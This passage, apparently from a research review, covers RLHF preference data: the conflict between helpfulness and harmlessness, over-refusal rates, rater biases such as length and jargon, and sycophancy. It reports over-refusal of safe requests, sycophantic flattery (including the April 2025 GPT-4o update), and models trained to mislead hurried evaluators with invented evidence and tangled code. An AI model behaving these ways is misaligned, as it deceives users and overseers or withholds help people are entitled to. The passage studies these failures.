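- **A refusal with redirection**, when even a partial answer would be unsafe. The model briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

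OpenAI compared this method with the older one in two otherwise identical models. On clearly malicious prompts, the new model's safe responses scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. The gains were small on harmless prompts and on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses.

The scale explains part of the large gain. A bare refusal automatically scored 1, and a response that added safety education scored 2, even if it did nothing to help with the user's stated task. The model was therefore almost certain to score higher once it learned to explain its refusals.

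The better evidence comes from human comparisons of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of responses without knowing which model had written which or seeing OpenAI's safety policy.

| Model | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer or refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Trained with safe completions | 90% | 53% |
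| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The first two rows compare the otherwise identical models, and the last two compare released models that also differed in many other ways. Reviewers rated the responses in the remaining pairs equally helpful. When asked which response better balanced helpfulness and safety, they were much more likely to choose the one from the model trained with safe completions.

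The method did not improve safety everywhere. In the controlled experiment, the new model gave slightly more unsafe responses to malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the researchers believe these extra failures were mostly minor. A model that tries to say something useful about every request has more chances to say something unsafe than one that refuses.

Yuan and colleagues also tested 620 prompts about dangerous biology, some of which only seemed dangerous. The two otherwise identical models were about equally safe, and the one trained with safe completions was about half a point more helpful. Among the released models, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

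### Inside a mixed preference model

Combining the aims in one preference model takes little extra work, so it matters whether the model learns both. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 preference models on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. They used three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small language models. They trained each size on helpfulness data alone, harmlessness data alone, and both together, three times with each dataset from different random starting conditions.

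They then took every test item that at least one of the two single-aim models judged correctly, and counted how many the mixed model also judged correctly. The mixed model got only 57% of these right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks.

These figures overstate the damage. When two models prefer different responses in a pair, one of them must be right. The two single-aim models disagreed so often that, on some tasks, at least one of them was right about almost every pair. No single model could match that without knowing which of the two to follow each time. On the helpfulness tasks, the mixed models averaged about 50% accuracy, compared with about 51% for the models trained only on helpfulness.

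The XSTest results show how well mixed training worked on safe and unsafe requests that can look alike. Each result is the share of pairs in which the model preferred the right response.

| Training data | Unsafe requests, where refusing is right | Safe requests, where answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

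The single-aim models nearly always gave the higher score to the same kind of response, whatever the request. The mixed models were less accurate on each group of requests than the better single-aim model, but only they could often tell the groups apart. They still gave a refusal the higher score for more than a third of the safe requests, so a policy trained on their scores would probably refuse too often.

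Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the cause in the models' neurons, the units whose outputs, called activations, carry information through the network. In each model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activations on the relevant data. The two single-aim models shared about half of their selected neurons, compared with 30% when the researchers chose neurons at random in the same proportions from each layer.

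The shared neurons had the largest effect on the mixed model's accuracy. When the researchers set their activations to zero, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same to neurons linked to only one aim lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The shared group was larger, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

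To test whether these neurons simply carry information useful for both aims, the researchers copied the neurons' activations from each single-aim model into the mixed model. They scored each task 1 if both copies moved its accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, so the same neurons served the two aims in conflicting ways. On helpfulness tasks the average was only −0.04, which is weak evidence of a conflict.

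The findings fit the 2022 experiments better than they first appear to. The largest language models in the two families have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues also found that small preference models were the most sensitive to how the two kinds of data were combined. A larger model may have enough capacity to represent helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Nobody has shown this by repeating the neuron analysis on a model with tens of billions of parameters, and better accuracy in large models doesn't prove that the two aims no longer conflict inside them.

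Both studies also used Anthropic's comparisons. This dataset still had more than 28,000 downloads a month in October 2026, and developers had used it to train over 500 public preference models. Any conflict specific to the data would have affected those models too.

### How often assistants refuse safe requests

On ordinary test prompts, the best-known assistants now rarely refuse a safe request. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 reports that the model refused 0.08% of benign prompts and responded harmlessly to 98.76% of prompts that broke the company's rules. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, responded harmlessly less often (97.27%) and refused slightly fewer benign prompts (0.05%), though the difference in refusals is too small to be sure of.

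*Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the refusal rate rose to 0.23% for Opus 4.5. The refusals were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model while still handling harmful requests well.

Medical questions like the parent's rarely lead to outright refusal either. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models medical questions in nine languages and counted the responses that declined to answer and gave no useful information. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of the time in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, both above its overall rate. These were benchmark questions, so few may have sounded dangerous, and the count leaves out vague or overcautious answers.

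*RefusalBench* (2026), which tested Claude models on biology research prompts, had very different results. It included 12 benign prompts and gave each one to the models five times.

| Type of safe request | Model | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benign prompts | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08% |
| Anthropic's benign prompts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.23% |
| Medical questions | GPT-4o | 0.44% |
| Medical questions | GPT-5.4 | 0.06% |
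| Medical questions | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% |
| Biology research | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% |
| Biology research | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |

The last two figures come from only 12 prompts, so they are weak evidence about biology questions in general. But they show that a model can refuse almost no benign prompts in one test and most of them in another. A single over-refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompts.

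A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the full *RefusalBench* set, which was three times as large and included more than the benign prompts, so they may have answered requests they should have refused. Refusal rates also depended on how the researchers framed the prompts. Nova Pro's rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7% under one alternative framing.

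Some refusals come from classifiers, programs separate from the assistant that developers run to block dangerous requests or responses. Anthropic says the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 will continue to block some benign cybersecurity requests because the model's greater skill in that area calls for a wider safety margin. The result is much the same for the user, but retraining the assistant on better comparisons would not change what the classifiers block.

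### How much of the conflict comes from the data

Much of the conflict that Bai and colleagues measured came from their harmlessness data. Many of the responses that counted as less harmful were simply unhelpful, so a preference model trained on these comparisons learns to favour unhelpful answers even when a better safe answer is possible. It's unsurprising, then, that this model predicts helpfulness choices worse than chance.

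Mu and colleagues' experiment at OpenAI gives more direct evidence. They greatly reduced over-refusal by adding examples of bad refusals to the data, without changing the aims. Meta's results suggest the same conclusion. Each of its two preference models beat chance on the other's comparisons, although each had been trained on some of the other's data.

Better data can't fully remove the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. One response answers fully, and the other refuses and explains the legal risks. Raters who judge the two qualities separately should call the first response more helpful and the second less harmful, and both judgments are correct.

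Safe-completion training reduces this conflict partly by counting a well-explained refusal as helpful. This is close to Askell and colleagues' broader aim of acting in people's best interests. The approach works well when the user is the person at risk, but less well when the user wants to harm someone else and no safe alternative would serve that goal.

The hardest cases are those in which the model can't tell who is asking. A security engineer and a criminal may ask for the same code. Anthropic found that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The question about a dangerous dose of painkiller could come from a worried parent or from someone considering an overdose. More accurate comparisons can teach the model to give a careful answer, but not to identify who is asking.

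## Qualities raters mistake for helpfulness

Length, tidy formatting and a confident tone often accompany good responses, so raters can come to favour them for their own sake. Raters can also favour a response because it agrees with the user. Even a slight bias towards these qualities matters, because the preference model learns it and training amplifies it.

### How training amplifies a slight lean

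Suppose raters compare responses of equal quality, one with bullet points and one without, and choose the bullet points 55% of the time. A preference model that learns this lean exactly will score the bulleted response about 0.2 points higher, because $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. The best policy under that preference model multiplies the odds of a bulleted response by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. If the starting model uses bullet points in 10% of its responses, the share after training depends on $\beta$:

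| $\beta$ | Responses with bullet points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 86% |

With the weakest of these penalties, the assistant nearly always uses bullet points, even though raters chose against them 45% of the time. This can happen without over-optimisation, because the preference model in the example predicts raters perfectly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the same process for agreement with the user. They showed that the direction of change depends on how agreement and score vary together across the starting model's responses. To a first approximation, only the gap in average scores matters. If a share $p$ of the starting responses agree with the user, and these score $g$ points higher on average than the rest, a small amount of training changes the share by about

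$$\frac{p(1-p)\,g}{\beta}$$

For the bullet points at $\beta = 1$, this gives a rise of 1.8 percentage points, close to the exact figure of 2. Because $g$ is an average, a feature raters don't care about can still spread if it tends to accompany something they value. In the researchers' computational experiments, such gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every setup they tried.

Agreement checks can't detect a bias that raters share. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), one source of shared bias is raters' working conditions, which can affect many raters at once.

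### Changing one feature at a time

Ordinary comparisons can't show which feature raters are responding to, because a good response may be longer, better organised and more confident at once. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it. These two rewrites formed the pair, so the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out.

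The researchers tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted. The researchers then gave the pairs to four preference models and to three general-purpose models acting as judges.

On average, the preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Across the five features, people slightly favored the version with less of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a strong preference model tended to favor the version with more (0.36).

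Some of the disagreement must be noise, since three votes don't always show which response people prefer. The rewriting was also imperfect. In the paper's example of a padded answer about exercise, the longer version adds technical terms and the advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day, so it differs in more than length.

### Length, formatting and jargon

Researchers have known for years that length influences preferences. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had to correct their summary results for it, and work from 2024 cited by Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length correlated with the labels in preference datasets. In the controlled pairs, the preference models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, even though the rewriting was meant to add words without adding substance. The general-purpose judges also differed most from people on length and vagueness.

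The researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the four preference models. When only one response was structured as a list, it was labelled the better response 65.5% of the time. In controlled pairs, where the rest of the response stayed the same, the preference models chose the list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The researchers suggest that the rates were higher in these pairs because a feature is more noticeable when nothing else changes.

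Jargon had the opposite result. The training labels favoured the response with more technical language 54.4% of the time, but people liked jargon less when the researchers isolated it. The labels had probably favoured jargon because it appeared in knowledgeable answers. The preference models had learned to reward the jargon itself, and their scores matched people's choices on fewer than half of these pairs. They did equally badly on vagueness, often scoring an answer with many general claims above one with a few specific ones.

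### Confident tone

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test confidence, and the evidence on it is less direct. Bai and colleagues' preference models had favoured the confident but wrong answer about US presidential elections. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) later looked for the same tendency in the company's human comparisons. They found that an authoritative manner was among the best predictors of raters' choices, and the best in some versions of the analysis.

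Their analysis covered 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's own views. The researchers then fitted the model

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters when the others are equal. This simple model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

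No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, close to the shift from 50% to 55% in the bullet-point example. The labels came from GPT-4, and the analysis can only adjust for the features it includes, so it shows what tended to accompany raters' choices, not what caused them.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy and found it in all of them. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. One assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

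Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of raters' choices in the helpfulness data. Raters also favoured truthful responses, all else being equal. The two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

To study that conflict, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten per cent of their brains. For each one, a model wrote a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and another that corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

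The preference model behind Claude 2 also usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than a flattering falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. When the correction was only "I don't think that's right", it scored the falsehood higher 95% of the time.

This test measures how well people resist a skilled argument more than how much they enjoy being agreed with. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the false beliefs. The researchers told the model to deceive people subtly, then picked the best of 4,096 attempts for each misconception. The hardest group includes some debatable items, such as the claim that people eat worse now because of processed food, and the researchers accept that a few of the claims they treated as misconceptions may be true.

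### How much comes from human comparisons

Optimizing responses against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, assistants grew more likely to adjust their feedback to the user's taste and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, answers became less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

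Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, traced this contribution through 13 saved versions of open models, from pretraining to release. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured two kinds of sycophancy, which turned out to have different origins:

- **Deferring to a claim in the question.** Every base model did this, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's.
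- **Abandoning an answer after an objection.** Base models largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training gave way more often than its base model did.

Some of the versions that gave way had learned only to imitate good responses and had not yet been trained on comparisons. Human comparisons therefore can't be the only cause, although the imitated responses may have come from assistants trained on preferences. Raters' choices still matter because they determine whether later training removes or strengthens the habit. Sharma and colleagues point out that training with a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it.

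### Flattering advice

Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants judged other people's conversations, so they had no personal stake in being right. They chose the flattering version only about half the time, while the general-purpose models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

People seem to react differently when the advice concerns them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with Reddit. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic replies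 compared with the non-sycophantic ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply presented as from AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

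Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were keener to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint covering two of the experiments, reported that participants rated the quality of the sycophantic assistant's responses about 9% higher. Neither a cold tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI reduced the harm.

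The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so they weren't choosing between responses as a paid rater does. Still, the results support the worry that people who judge replies to their own prompts will reward agreement. The results also give a reason to distrust satisfaction ratings for personal advice, because the replies people rated higher made them less willing to make amends.

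The same researchers tested 11 widely used models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts where Reddit users had judged the writer to be wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw the consequences in ChatGPT after it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind the product, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

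The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable responses. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's community forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

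OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the model because users had responded well in a trial, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the model had been trained to earn. OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave each reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings.

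OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give expert testers' impressions more weight.

### Sycophancy in recent models

Newer models are not always less sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave eight Gemini models from three generations 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or agreement. On a scale from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43, the 2.5 generation was clearly worse, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview averaged 1.42. The models were most likely to be sycophantic when asked to praise the user's intelligence or abilities.

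That study has serious limitations. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was both the main judge and the highest-scoring model. The five people who checked its judgments were the author, three of the author's relatives and one other person.

Tests with isolated prompts may also miss what happens when an assistant has information about its user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, then asked several models for personal advice with and without this context. A summary of the user, like those assistants keep in memory, increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. The GPT 5.1 result suggests that developers can personalise an assistant without making it more sycophantic, although one model in one study is limited evidence.

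Small changes in wording can alter the results too. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which users object to a model's answer. The rate at which models followed the user changed by 14 to 50 percentage points depending on whether the user named an alternative answer. Yao and colleagues add that a model may change its answers less often because it was already more certain of them. It might still give the user's opinion just as much weight on questions where it is unsure.

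The newest models in these studies date from late 2025, so the results are a rough guide to assistants at the start of 2026. They support the conclusion that sycophancy persisted after the GPT-4o episode and varied between models, but they are not enough to rank developers.

### Correcting the preference model

Developers can try to remove a bias by changing the preference model's training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature and rewrote the rejected response to include it. The preference model then learned from examples in which, for instance, the response with more jargon was the worse one. The table shows how its disagreement with people changed.

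| Feature | Change in disagreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Formatting | +4.7 |

The method worked where the preference model had favored a feature much more than people did. It made things worse for formatting, where the model had already matched human preferences, and for flattery, which the model had chosen slightly less often than people did. Developers therefore need to measure human preferences before deciding whether a feature needs correcting. RewardBench scores barely changed, though they predict training results poorly.

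A more direct approach is to subtract a penalty from the score during reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest correction that stops agreement from increasing, which is a penalty on responses that agree with the user. To apply it, a developer has to identify agreement reliably. This correction also doesn't remove any sycophancy the starting model already had.

Instructions can also help. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation that the Claude 2 preference model scored with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's promise to provide them. The model then chose less sycophantic responses, though its choices were still far from those of an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Keough told the Gemini models directly to challenge false premises, which lowered the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16. A longer instruction to reason through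 several steps lowered it only to 1.42. For raters, the equivalent is a guideline such as NVIDIA's, which treats length mainly as a tie-breaker.

Other corrections apply only when comparing finished assistants. To separate style from substance, evaluators can add a term for it to the Bradley–Terry rule:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

Here $s$ is an assistant's strength, $\ell$ is the length of its response and $\gamma$ measures how much voters favour length. Ranking assistants by $s$ alone gives longer answers no automatic advantage. But if an assistant's answers are longer because they are more complete, this adjustment can remove some of the credit the assistant deserves. The adjustment also doesn't change what the preference model rewards in training.

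### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that a penalty can succeed on its own terms and still make an assistant worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong preference model, using the reward

$$R = r - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They compared training without a penalty ($\lambda = 0$) to training with each of two penalties, the stronger of which was $\lambda = 8$, and repeated each setting four times.

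| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also became less accurate on trivia and more confident. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only response length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy.

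The researchers call this reward bias substitution. Biases tend to be correlated, so when a penalty makes exploiting one bias less rewarding, training can push the policy towards exploiting another. For example, hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it and makes responses sound more certain. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the loss of accuracy, but not exactly how. Shorter answers may also have given a small model less room to work out the correct answer.

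Sycophantic responses can also be shorter. Among 14,375 responses to Reddit posts whose writers had been at fault, the ones that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. Explaining why someone was wrong takes more words. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement in personal advice, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

Standard tests can miss such effects because they score a fixed set of responses, while training moves the policy towards new ones. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on a fixed set can always distinguish a correction that worked from one that went too far or strengthened another bias. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every response, because the same corrected preference model can have different effects on different starting policies.

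They also re-tested a published correction for length bias on five preference models. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter answers on one benchmark, and all five favoured longer ones on a set of mathematics problems. The pooled figure was misleading because training depends on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

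The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. They advise developers to use the corrected preference model to select responses or train a policy, starting from at least two different models, and then to measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy together. This can rule out substitution only among the features measured.

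### Telling a bias from a taste

Many of these features do help readers. A list can make instructions easier to follow, a longer answer may cover an important exception, and technical terms save specialists time. Confidence is useful when the assistant is likely to be right, and agreeing with the user is right when the user is correct. A developer who removed these features entirely would override reasonable preferences that raters hold.

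*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for distinguishing helpful agreement from sycophancy. A response is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or self-image, the response moves towards it, and this makes the response less sound, for example by leaving out a needed correction. Under this rule, sympathising with a tenant whose heating has failed is not sycophantic, but assuring them that they can stop paying rent, without checking whether the law allows it, would be. The researchers have tried the rule on only 48 examples, and judges may still disagree about what counts as less sound.

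Comparing responses that differ in only one feature helps show whether people like that feature or something that usually accompanies it. People still chose lists when the content stayed the same, so they seem to like lists themselves. They liked jargon less when it was the only difference, which suggests that they had valued something that came with it.

But a stable taste can still be harmful, as the experiments on personal conflicts show, so a study also has to measure how the response affects people. Researchers could give tenants the same legal information as a list or as plain paragraphs, ask which they prefer, and then test whether they can work out what to do about a broken boiler. A preference for the list would be a legitimate taste if its readers did at least as well on the test, and a bias worth correcting if they did worse.

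Few studies of sycophancy include people. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure it and found that current work does not evaluate how people perceive the responses. Researchers could test whether an assistant agrees with whoever is asking, without making judgments about taste, by describing the same dispute to it twice, once as the tenant and once as the landlord. If the assistant tells each of them that the other is entirely to blame, at least one of its answers is wrong.

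## Answers that raters cannot check

Raters sometimes reward plain errors because they don't notice them. Bai and colleagues' raters, for example, often preferred responses with dead web links. The preference model trained on their choices favoured a wrong account of US presidential elections over an honest "I don't know". That account began with a claim to have searched Google, then gave the number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250. The real figures are 538 and 270.

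Anthropic did not expect its raters to do much fact-checking. Three obstacles can stop a rater from catching an error:

- **Knowledge.** The rater doesn't know enough to see that the answer is wrong. Someone who has never learned how US elections work has no reason to doubt the figure of 270 electors.
- **Time.** The rater could find the error, but only by opening every link, running the program or reading the source.
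- **Consequences.** Nobody can tell yet. A message to a landlord may read well and still not get the heating repaired.

Extra time also helps with gaps in knowledge, because the rater can look things up. It doesn't help with consequences that haven't happened yet.

### An experiment with time limits

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns from rewards that imitate hurried people's judgments. They used two tasks with known answers so they could check people's judgments against them.

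In the reading task, a model answered a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the story but had only three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

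The researchers trained models of 7 billion parameters with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two preference models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such stories. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a preference model. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem.

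Evaluators then judged responses to 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether a response came from the model before or after training.

| Measure | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Reading, judgments of arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
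| Incorrect responses approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second case, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The false positive rate in the last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't affect it.

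The trained models' errors were harder to spot, although evaluators worked no less hard to find them. Evaluators used the full three minutes in the reading task, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds) than on the original model's (540 seconds). In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for one answer. In the programming task, its incorrect programs were more tangled. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but evaluators could see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but evaluators struggled to follow it, and it passed all three tests they wrote.

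As a control, the researchers repeated the training with a reward given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, and approval of incorrect responses rose much less than before. This suggests that the problem came mainly from the mismatch between the original rewards and correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Problems with the reading task

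In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found that the reading task gave the model little chance of answering correctly. The software cut each story to a few hundred tokens before the model received it. According to GPT-4o, this removed the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The preference models were never given the story, so they could only judge how convincing an argument sounded.

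The critics then reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer Llama model and written reasoning before each answer. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose.

Chandna and colleagues reran only this version and did not repeat the human evaluations. Their criticism applies less to programming, though the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions there, and its 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

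In a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team said that reinforcement learning software commonly cuts long texts. They said they had withheld the story from the preference model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This is a reasonable way to represent hurried raters, but it doesn't explain why the model that answers should not see the story either. A developer would normally give that model the material it needs.

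The critique does little to weaken the finding about people, which is that evaluators with three minutes per question approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. But the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF produces such a persuasive model, and the models were small and are now about three years old. The evaluators also judged one response at a time, whereas raters who compare two responses might notice a contradiction between them and look more closely.

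*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a shopping benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language measured also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. On political questions the increases were smaller, between about 4% and 10%.

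### Advice that disappoints later

Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with shopping chatbots. The chatbot could see the details of three products, while the user knew only what they needed. The researchers measured how well each user did with the formula

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the user buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product doesn't meet the user's need} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

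Suppose a user needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the chatbot admits this, the user buys nothing and $U$ is 0. If it falsely says that the cheapest one has 8K, the user buys it, expecting a $U$ of 1 but getting −1. The false answer therefore looks 1 point better than the honest one right after the conversation, but 1 point worse once the television arrives.

The researchers trained chatbots on comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which played the part of the user. For one group of chatbots, the model judged right after the conversation. For the other, it was first given some information about how the purchase had turned out. Satisfaction rose during training in both groups, but $U$ rose only with hindsight and fell below zero with immediate judgments.

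The method can use outcomes simulated by a language model instead of real ones, as long as the model's prediction doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the chatbot can't earn a higher reward by making the user too optimistic.

The researchers then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the conversation, learned whether their purchase met their need, and rated the conversation again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

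| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
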